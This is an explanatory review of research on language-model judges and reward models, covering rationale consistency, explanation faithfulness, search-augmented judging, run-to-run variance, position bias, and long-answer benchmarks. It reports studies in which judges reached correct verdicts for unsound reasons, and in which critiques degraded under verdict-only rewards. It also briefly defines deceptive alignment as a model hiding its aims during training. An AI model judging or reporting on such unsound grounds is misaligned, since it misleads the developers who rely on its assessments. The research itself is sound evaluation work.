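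In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the name of the game, A used hashtags, A exceeded the limit, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were that B announced its advertisements were "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled each option clearly. It matched none of the expert's four points and scored 0. The larger o3 matched three and scored 0.75.

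Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4. The scores were almost identical whether Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 compared the lists. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a judge gives only five reasons and can score poorly if some of them are real problems that the human expert didn't mention.

The measure also doesn't directly detect invented errors. If a judge matches three of four human reasons and fills its other two slots with faults that don't exist, it scores 0.75, the same as a judge whose two extra reasons are true. R-Align has a related limitation, because it looks for the decisive reason in a critique and doesn't check all the other statements.

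Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term is unfortunate because in AI safety it usually refers to a model that behaves well during training while hiding different aims. Their experiments don't test for hidden aims, and the o3-mini example can be explained by a judge that looks at formatting and doesn't count characters.

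### What happens when only the verdict earns a reward

Developers often train generative judges by rewarding correct verdicts. The reward doesn't depend on the critique, so the critique can get worse without being penalized. Wang and colleagues found that after such training, rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on their general test set and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing.

After the judge was trained on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge also became more likely to make vague claims, such as saying that code contained a logical error without locating it. A developer who looked only at verdict accuracy would have missed this deterioration.

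Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two scores, so a good critique earns nothing if the verdict is wrong. The first score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second is average precision, which rewards the judge for placing the reasons that match human ones near the top of its list:

$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

Here $h$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of matches among the judge's first $k$ reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, then $P_1=1$ and $P_3=2/3$, so a correct verdict gets $(1+2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it gets only about 0.16.

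With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.372 on the general test set. It improved much less on creative writing, which the judge had not trained on, and reached 0.253. Verdicts also became more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1%, up from 70.0% with the reward for verdicts alone, and the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0%, up from 75.7%. Rewarding only the critique did not work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

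A policy trained with the improved judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

R-Align, a paper from another team, partly confirms this. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of spuriously correct verdicts from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the critique as well lowered that share to 29.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, however, verdict-only training slightly reduced the share on HelpSteer3.

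Both methods need good explanations to learn from. Wang and colleagues use human explanations, which are expensive. Lai and colleagues mostly use explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, so a judge trained on them could learn Gemini's mistakes.

### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A critique can match a human explanation perfectly and still have had no effect on the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, therefore changed details that should not matter and checked whether the verdict and the explanation changed. In most trials, a judge compared two summaries that the same language model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win.

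The judges saw the pairs under five conditions. In the first, the summaries had no labels. In the second, one was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional summarising program. The third swapped these labels, and the fourth used an official-looking badge that conveyed no information. In the fifth, the judge gave a verdict under the swapped labels, was told the original labels and then judged again.

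Five small open models served as judges. With a plain prompt, they almost never declared a tie, even without labels. In the fifth condition, which asked them to reconsider with new labels, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. This is weaker evidence that labels drive verdicts than it looks, for two reasons. Swapping the labels had barely changed verdicts under the plain prompt, and no condition asked a judge to reconsider without new labels, so some of the changes may come from asking twice.

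Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a vector and computed

$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos(\text{explanation}_1,\text{explanation}_2)}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They report average values of 0.75 to 0.81 in the label tests. By their formula, those values imply cosines between about −0.5 and −0.6, so the two vectors would point in largely opposite directions. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, and the figure is probably an error.

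Their tests of writing style give more believable values. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted the plain judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed by 0.14 to 0.18. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the shifts to 9 to 14 points for verdicts and 0.22 to 0.28 for explanations.

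A stricter procedure helped. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, but gives no score or verdict. It can't edit these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores on them alone. The verdict follows from the scores. With this procedure, padding shifted verdicts by at most 2 points and explanations by 0.08 to 0.11. The judges also recognised 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs as ties.

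These results come from small models judging short summaries, without confidence intervals or repeated runs. A changed explanation isn't necessarily false, since a judge could give two different true reasons for the same verdict. Still, the padding test shows that irrelevant text can change the reasons a judge gives even when its verdict stays the same.

### Letting the judge look things up

If judges hallucinate because they lack facts, an obvious remedy is to let them search. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to do this in *OPENREWARD*. The judge receives a question and two long answers, begins to compare them, and can pause to search Wikipedia, arXiv or the medical database PubMed. The program adds the results to the judge's context, and the judge then searches again or chooses the better answer. Unlike the claim checkers described earlier, it chooses what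 to look up instead of testing every claim.

To produce training examples without human labels, Hu and colleagues had a language model write a question about a document. A language model then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. They made more than 27,000 such pairs and trained the judge with GRPO. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus another 0.5 if the judge also chose a suitable search tool.

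This condition proved necessary. The judge stopped searching and started guessing when Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, and it searched excessively when they rewarded searching regardless of the verdict.

OpenReward chose the intended answer in 91.3% of new pairs made in the same way (a later comparison in the paper implies a slightly lower figure). Giving search tools to large general models without further training helped much less, raising GPT-4o from 54.1% to 62.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 51.3% to 53.0%. The most informative comparison is with RM-R1, a judge built on the same base model, which reached 68.0% after additional training on the same pairs without search. Search therefore seems to account for much of OpenReward's advantage, although the two judges' training also differed in other ways.

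The labels show which answer was written with the document, which is not quite the same as which answer is more accurate. In one example from Hu and colleagues, an answer begins with a statement that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic, so a judge could reject it without checking any facts. Clues like this can't explain the whole result, or RM-R1 would have done better after training on the same pairs. But OpenReward's results were less impressive on two existing benchmarks, where it averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for RRM-7B, which doesn't search.

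Hu and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rate the judgments for factuality on a scale from 1 to 3. OpenReward averaged 2.83, DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47 and RM-R1 1.73. Search thus seems to reduce false statements in critiques as well as wrong verdicts, but the paper doesn't break down the remaining errors.

In experiments that help to fill that gap, Kumar and colleagues gave judges the correct source directly, as a perfect search would. The judges still flagged 15% of the supported claims in the labelled set, which, together with their balanced accuracy, implies that they accepted more than a quarter of the unsupported ones. On summaries of long documents, providing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

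A search can also return the wrong document, which can be worse than having no source. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the correct source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another question. Trimming the correct source did not make the judge more accurate. When it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, it found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% with the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In the same experiment, requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

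A judge may not use the right evidence even when it finds it. OpenReward's training rewards the choice of search tool and the verdict, but not whether the verdict is based on the search results. In a case that Hu and colleagues present as a success, the judge compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searched Wikipedia and found material on Slavic influence that agreed with answer A. It then chose A because that answer was more detailed and specific, which it had noted before searching.

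## How much does the score of the same answer change from one run to the next?

A judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on more than a third of repeated comparisons. With sampling switched off, many recent judges repeat nearly all their verdicts. Swapping the order of two answers, rewording the rubric or replacing the judge with a newer version can then affect the verdicts more than chance does.

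### Sampling the judge's words

A language model computes a number $z_i$ for every token that could come next and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to print a score, and at a sampling temperature of $T=1$ it gives a probability of 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6. Two runs will print the same score 46% of the time. At $T=0.5$ the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and two runs agree 65% of the time. As $T$ approaches 0, the judge always prints 7. A judge that writes a critique first samples hundreds of tokens this way, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different argument and score.

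Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured the effect on three open-weight judges: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge rated the same items three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well a judge agreed with itself:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. The correction for chance has a large effect when one verdict dominates. If a judge labels half of all summaries faulty and two runs disagree on 10% of them, then $D_e=0.5$ and alpha is 0.8. If it labels only 5% faulty, $D_e$ is 0.095,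 and the same 10% disagreement gives an alpha slightly below zero.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

SummaC contains about 5,200 test summaries, and the judge labels each one as consistent or inconsistent with its source article. If the two verdicts were equally common, Llama's 0.33 would mean that two runs disagree on about a third of the summaries. On MT-Bench, the judge compares two chatbots' replies in a two-turn conversation and picks the better one or marks a tie. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the 761 conversations.

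Consistency also depended on which quality the judge rated. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked for scores from 1 to 5 on summaries, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were fairly consistent when rating coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable when rating fluency. Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt, or telling the judge to think step by step, changed alpha by less than 0.02.

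Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy on SummaC from a single-run average of 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama. With sampling switched off (temperature 0), the three judges scored 79.2%, 69.3% and 58.4%. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the losses are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A safer reading is that it made little difference to accuracy. That would make sense, since a judge at temperature 0 still writes only one critique, and its verdict may not be the one that most critiques would have reached.

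### Why other judges look much steadier

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports almost the opposite. Its 17 judges rated each item three to five times at temperature 0, with caching disabled so that they couldn't return stored replies. On MT-Bench, alpha between runs was above 0.9 for 15 of the judges, and the lowest was 0.89. On JudgeBench, which has 350 harder comparisons with objectively correct answers, alpha was above 0.9 for only 10 judges, and the lowest was 0.84.

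The most similar models in the two studies are Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which have the same number of parameters. Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 on MT-Bench in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, while Llama 3.3 reached 0.95 in Norman and colleagues' study. The most likely reason for the difference is temperature. According to Norman and colleagues, earlier work found that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

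The studies differ in other ways, though. Norman and colleagues used all 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, while Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only those that at least two people had rated. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted most models' built-in reasoning, so those models sampled fewer words before giving a verdict. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1, the only judge in *Rating Roulette* without it, was the least consistent. Size doesn't explain consistency either, since Qwen 3 8B was the steadiest of the 17 judges on both benchmarks despite being one of the smallest.

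A more direct test varied the temperature while keeping the judge the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7 and returned only numbers. A judge's totals for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, averaged over the panel. Eleven of the judges then scored a smaller set of essays at temperature 0. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, and one judge's scores no longer changed between runs at temperature 0.

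Temperature hardly affected how strict a judge was. Each judge's average score moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings, so sampling scatters a judge's scores around about the same average.

Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although the only evidence for the date is the author's own records. The temperature test on the full panel came later. The judges in this study could not write a critique before scoring, and scores may vary more when they can.

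These essays are the longest texts in the studies of repeated scoring described here, and school essays usually run to a few hundred words. SummaC uses short news summaries and MT-Bench uses chat replies. None of these experiments repeatedly scored anything as long as the 3,200-token answers in *Long-form RewardBench*. Scores might vary less for longer texts because the judge has more evidence, or vary more because there are more details it can catch in one run and miss in the next. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

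### The same text in a different batch

A sequence classifier doesn't sample words, so it should return the same score for the same answer every time. In practice it may not, because computers round numbers. In the 16-bit format that many models use, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts it processes together.

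The resulting error in a classifier's score is usually tiny. A generative judge at temperature 0 doesn't sample, but a tiny error can still reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens, and everything the judge writes afterwards may differ. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini as a judge at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and the judge's scores still changed between runs. They note that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs under these settings, but they don't identify the cause.

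Software faults can make the problem much worse. The software for RewardBench, a test suite for reward models, measures how often a model's scores agree with labelled preferences. One user ran the same classifier on the same data three times, changing only the batch size, and got agreement of 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. According to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, reruns on the same data covered 985 prompts, so the first and last figures differ by about 50 verdicts.

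Much of that gap was avoidable. The user had put the conversations in the wrong format for the classifier. The program also cut off long inputs and padded short ones in ways that could change the score. After the maintainers changed the truncation and padding settings, agreement ranged from 0.465 to 0.479 across five batch sizes. With the correct conversation format as well, it ranged from 0.452 to 0.461 across four.

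In one model that Interconnects examined, the program cut off the end of a long input and failed to put back the end-of-text marker. The classifier reads its score at that marker, so the score could come from the wrong place. Short answers never reach the length limit, so a developer who tests only on those won't see the fault.

Another fault directly changed the score of a single text. When the maintainers put five copies of one text into a batch, a classifier based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. In the same kind of test, a classifier with a different architecture scored all five copies −1.11.

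Interconnects expects an unavoidable error of 1 to 3% in most results of this type. It also suggests that models are more stable when they score good answers far above bad ones, because noise then rarely changes which answer scores higher, but its own figures give this little support. The strongest model in the reruns had by far the widest average gap, yet its agreement rose from 0.764 to 0.776 when the batch size increased from 1 to 20. Two weaker models, run with the corrected settings, changed by about one percentage point.

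### Which answer comes first

A pairwise judge's verdict can also change with the order in which it reads the two answers. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. On MT-Bench the rate ranged from 3.5% to 18.9%. On JudgeBench the best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, changed their verdict on about 2% of pairs, while GPT-4o mini changed it on 38%.

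A judge can be very repeatable and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B ranked first on repeatability, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs on MT-Bench, but swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts there and 36.7% on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also measure position bias, the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins, but this is harder to interpret than the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B has a position bias of 0.192, yet its flip rate of 18.9% could produce a bias of at most about 0.095, because each flipped pair can move the share by only half a pair. Ties may explain the rest, since many ties would lower the first answer's share of wins without favouring the second.

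The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Order probably matters most when it is hard to tell which answer is better, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often on JudgeBench, the harder set. If difficulty is the cause, a pairwise judge would be especially prone to flip when comparing long answers from one policy, since they tend to be close in quality.

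### Rewording the instructions

Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning may make a judge stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli tested this with a paraphrased rubric in each of two languages. The English essays came from ASAP, an American collection in which two trained raters had scored each essay. Sunkavalli ranked the judges from most lenient to strictest under each version of the rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings.

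In Portuguese, tau was 0.89, so about 95% of judge pairs kept the same order. In English it was only 0.56, so more than a fifth of the pairs switched order. A developer who chose a judge because it seemed lenient could find it among the stricter ones after a minor edit to the prompt.

Changing the structure of the rubric also had large effects. When the judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their strictness relative to human scores shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. The largest shift was roughly 140 points out of 1,000.

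Norman and colleagues used only one comparison prompt, so their high figures for repeatability hold for a judge whose instructions never change.

### Replacing the judge

Providers replace their models every few months. Sunkavalli compared the average scores that older and newer models gave the same 977 Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
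| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To check whether chance could explain these differences, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped their signs at random and recorded the largest resulting shift. All five real shifts exceeded the 99% limit from this test. The shifts went in different directions, even within a model family. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. A developer who kept the same pass mark through the second update would have seen students' essays suddenly appear to get worse.

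All the judges ran on one commercial platform, so the software serving the models may cause part of any shift in scores, though users of the platform see the same shift either way. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, before it could score the English essays. Norman and colleagues completed their runs within five weeks and say they can't tell how stable the same hosted judges would be over a longer period.

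Judges are often checked by correlating their scores with human scores, but correlation doesn't detect changes of this kind. Subtracting 133 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Across Sunkavalli's 12 judges, average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points, while every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Quadratically weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, depends partly on the level of the scores. It changed clearly in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would leave it unchanged.

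An easy safeguard is to keep a fixed set of essays and rescore them whenever the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

Switching to another company's judge may change the standard as well as the strictness. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs for each of several measures. Scores for the same output differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, so shifting one judge's scale wouldn't have reconciled them. When rating whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini rejected causal links that the source didn't state outright, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences.

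### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy for noise is to score an answer several times and take the mean. Suppose that the scores of one judge vary for two reasons: real differences in how it rates the answers, with variance $\sigma_A^2$, and random variation between runs, with variance $\sigma_E^2$. The reliability of a single run is the share of the total variance that comes from the answers:

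$$r=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

If the errors in different runs are independent, averaging $k$ runs divides $\sigma_E^2$ by $k$ and leaves $\sigma_A^2$ alone. The reliability of the average is then

$$r_k=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.5$ and four runs, this gives $2/2.5=0.8$. The gains shrink as the number of runs grows:

| Reliability of one run | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
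|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If we treat alpha as a rough stand-in for $r$, Llama 3.1 would need about 12 runs per comparison to reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, and Qwen3 would need four. Of Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges, nine reached 0.8 with one run at a temperature of 0.7, and the other three with two. They needed fewer runs partly because the essays varied widely in quality, which makes $\sigma_A^2$ large. If the essays were all about equally good, the same noise would lower $r$ considerably.

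Averaging over many answers also reduces noise, and benchmarks depend on this. Dalerci and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its score for a single item was typically 0.04 to 0.05. The average over all 200 items was much steadier, with 95% confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

Even this much noise can affect a ranking. Dalerci and colleagues rank 39 models whose summarisation scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbouring models are less than 0.01 apart on average. They therefore advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers. The judge supplies only some of the measures behind each model's score, so its noise has less effect, but the choice of test items adds more uncertainty. When that was included, 16 models shared the top tier in question answering. A benchmark can reduce the uncertainty by adding items,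 but a training loop has to use a separate score for each answer.

Averaging can't remove an error that is the same in every run. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a constant bias $b$ plus random noise. The expected squared error of an average of $k$ runs is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}$$

and only the second term shrinks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 189 points below the human scores on average. With the panel's typical noise of 43 points, the formula gives an error of about 194 points for one run and 190 for four, and no number of runs can bring it below 189. The judge's real error was larger, at 243 points even after averaging three runs, because it also disagreed with the human scores about individual essays.

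This also explains why a majority vote could improve accuracy in *Rating Roulette*. The vote corrected mistakes that a judge made in one run out of three, but not those it made in every run.

Sometimes a developer can turn a constant bias into one that averages out. If a pairwise judge favours whichever answer comes first, running it once in each order cancels the advantage, while running it twice in the same order repeats the error. Using several judges works similarly when some are too strict and others too lenient. Dalerci and colleagues suggest this for future work.

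It would have helped only partly with the essays, because 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the human raters. The average of the whole panel would still have been 88 points below the human scores. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services, so their level is open to question. But on the English essays, all 11 remaining judges were also stricter than the trained raters.

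Removing a bias that the judges share requires some human scores. Sunkavalli corrected each judge's average using 100 essays that people had already scored, and the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160.

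## How accurate are reward models on long answers?

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy by having it score answers that someone has already ranked and counting how often it scores the top-ranked answer highest. On long answers, the strongest models do this about three-quarters of the time when other language models did most of the ranking. When people did the ranking and the researchers had removed the easy cases, some well-known reward models did little better than chance. These tests check only which answer the model chooses, so a correct choice counts in full even if the model made it for an unsound reason.

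### Picking the best of four answers

*Long-form RewardBench*, by Huang and colleagues, tests both classifiers and generative judges on five types of task, using prompts from existing collections. Lengths are average token counts.

| Task | Source of prompts | Items | Better answer | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Quora | 227 | 1,463 | 1,013 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | RAGBench | 239 | 995 | 640 |
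| Chat | WildChat | 332 | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing | LongWriter | 328 | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Mathematics | DeltaBench | 458 | 6,182 | 5,878 |

The items add up to 1,584, although the paper gives a total of 1,816.

More than 15 language models wrote the answers, and Huang and colleagues discarded any answer under 200 tokens. GPT-4o scored the answers for every task except mathematics, where a rule supplied the labels. The researchers then picked one answer at random as the "chosen" one, along with three that had scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the chosen answer with each of the three, and the item stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen answer was clearly better every time.

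A reward model must rank the chosen answer above all three others, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. In mathematics, there were too few wrong answers for each right one, so the model compares only two answers and guessing gives 50%. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy from guessing would be about 32%.

Picking the best of four answers is much harder than picking the better of two, because the reward model must score the best answer above each of the other three. If it gets each comparison right with probability $p$, and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability $p^3$. A model that is right in 91% of single comparisons would then pick the best of four only 75% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, because all three involve the same best answer, but a score of 75% on best-of-four is still clearly better than 75% on pairs.

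Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with only 3 billion parameters, scored highest at 74.9%. GPT-4.1 followed with 74.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter classifier from the Allen Institute for AI each scored 74.4%. These four scores fall within half a percentage point, or about eight items, so their order means little.

At least one of the winner's published figures is probably wrong. Its five task scores have a weighted average of 75.5%, but its published overall score is 74.9%. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of most other models. Its question answering score is also unusually high, at 87.5%, when no model outside its own family got above 61.1%.

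Classifiers got the highest scores in chat (81.2%) and writing (83.1%), and Huang and colleagues conclude that they perform better overall. But two of the top four models are generative judges, so the classifiers' main advantage is their lower cost, since they are much smaller than the commercial judges.

Judges did better in mathematics, where a model can work through the solution before giving a verdict. All but one of the listed classifiers scored between 65% and 73%. Of the six judges, only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored over 90%, although Huang and colleagues say that generative models reach that level. The other five scored between 70% and 80.1%.

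### Scoring each answer separately

The judges got these results by reading all the candidates together and selecting the best. With pointwise scoring, most of them did much worse:

| Judge | Selecting the best | Scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

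Part of this drop comes from ties, because the benchmark counts an item as wrong if the judge gives the best answer and any other answer the same score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.8% on answers based on retrieved documents, far below the 25% expected from random scores. Ties are the most plausible explanation, since the alternative is that the judge consistently scored worse answers higher. Classifiers almost never produce ties because their scores have many decimal places.

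A tie is also less harmful in training than this count suggests. Under GRPO, two answers with the same score get the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which is better, but it doesn't learn to prefer the worse one either.

Claude Opus 4 may be an exception to the drop. Its overall result for separate scoring is given as 58.9%, but that can't be the average of its results on the five tasks, which range from 66.4% to 82.5%. If the task results are correct, the overall figure should be about 73.4%, almost the same as its 74.4% for selecting.

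Small models trained specifically for judging often failed to give a usable answer at all. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave none on 73.9% of the best-of-four items when scoring and on 68.8% when selecting. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training on pairs, which left most such judges unable to follow instructions for any other format.

### Finding one error in a long answer

Answers written by two different models differ in many ways, so a reward model can choose correctly between them without noticing any particular error. Huang and colleagues therefore built a second test in which the two answers are identical except for text inserted into one of them.

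Gemini 2.5 answered 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two copies of each answer. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy, and a similar statement that was true or harmless at the same place in the other. If they had changed only the first copy, a reward model could have picked the right one just because the other was interrupted. GPT-4o wrote the factual statements to fit the surrounding text, and the harmful phrases came from a prepared list.

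The number of insertion points grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. With two kinds of error, this gives

$$2\times100\times(1+2+\dots+8)=7{,}200$$

pairs, which is the total in the paper. The match suggests that each pair contains a single error, so that in the longest answers a model has to notice one bad sentence in 8,000 tokens.

GPT-4o was most accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end, a weakness researchers had already observed when language models search long documents. The classifier in the test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error came near the end.

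Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this from its training pairs, which begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Another possible cause is that a classifier computes its score at the final token, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. If the pattern holds in training, a false claim in a report's introduction would lower the policy's reward less than the same claim in the conclusion.

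These results cover only two models, both from 2024, so they don't show that judges and classifiers in general behave this way. The inserted errors were also all single sentences, which excludes errors such as a missing side effect or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 30,000 pairs, divided into four groups by length. The classifiers were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. This suggests that a developer can train a classifier on shorter answers without losing much accuracy on longer ones.

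### Is length the problem?

Huang and colleagues report that reward models perform significantly worse on long answers than on general text. The gap is large when measured against the original RewardBench, whose answers average about 195 tokens. The 16 models with scores on both tests did about 20 points worse on long answers. But the original RewardBench uses pairs of answers, so guessing would score 50%.

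RewardBench 2 is harder and mostly uses best-of-four items. Its answers are also short, averaging 312 tokens. The top model scored 74.9% on both RewardBench 2 and the long-form test. Across all 22 models in the main table, long-form scores were only 1.5 points lower on average, and seven models did better on the long answers. This suggests that most of the 20-point gap comes from the harder format and choice of items, but the two tests contain different tasks, so length could still reduce accuracy.

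The results within *Long-form RewardBench* support the same conclusion. Its writing and question-answering tasks both use the best-of-four format, but the writing answers are about twice as long. Leaving aside the two Skywork models with the odd results, every listed model still did better on writing.

Results are much worse on *Long-RewardBench*, a benchmark with a similar name, but it tests long inputs rather than long answers. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens, and two or more answers to compare. On questions about a single document, most of the four judges in their first experiment did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

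Some of these judges did worse than random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on a reasoning task with 128,000 tokens of context. A judge that lost track of the text and guessed should still be right about half the time, so many of its verdicts were probably unusable. Tang and colleagues do report that judges often broke the required format or contradicted their own explanations. The labels also have weaknesses because they come from automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L. The experiment is relevant to judges that must check a report against many pages of sources, but it doesn't measure how well they rate a long report.

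### When models write the labels

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that the model-made labels in *Long-form RewardBench* may make the test circular and favour judges that share the labelling models' biases.

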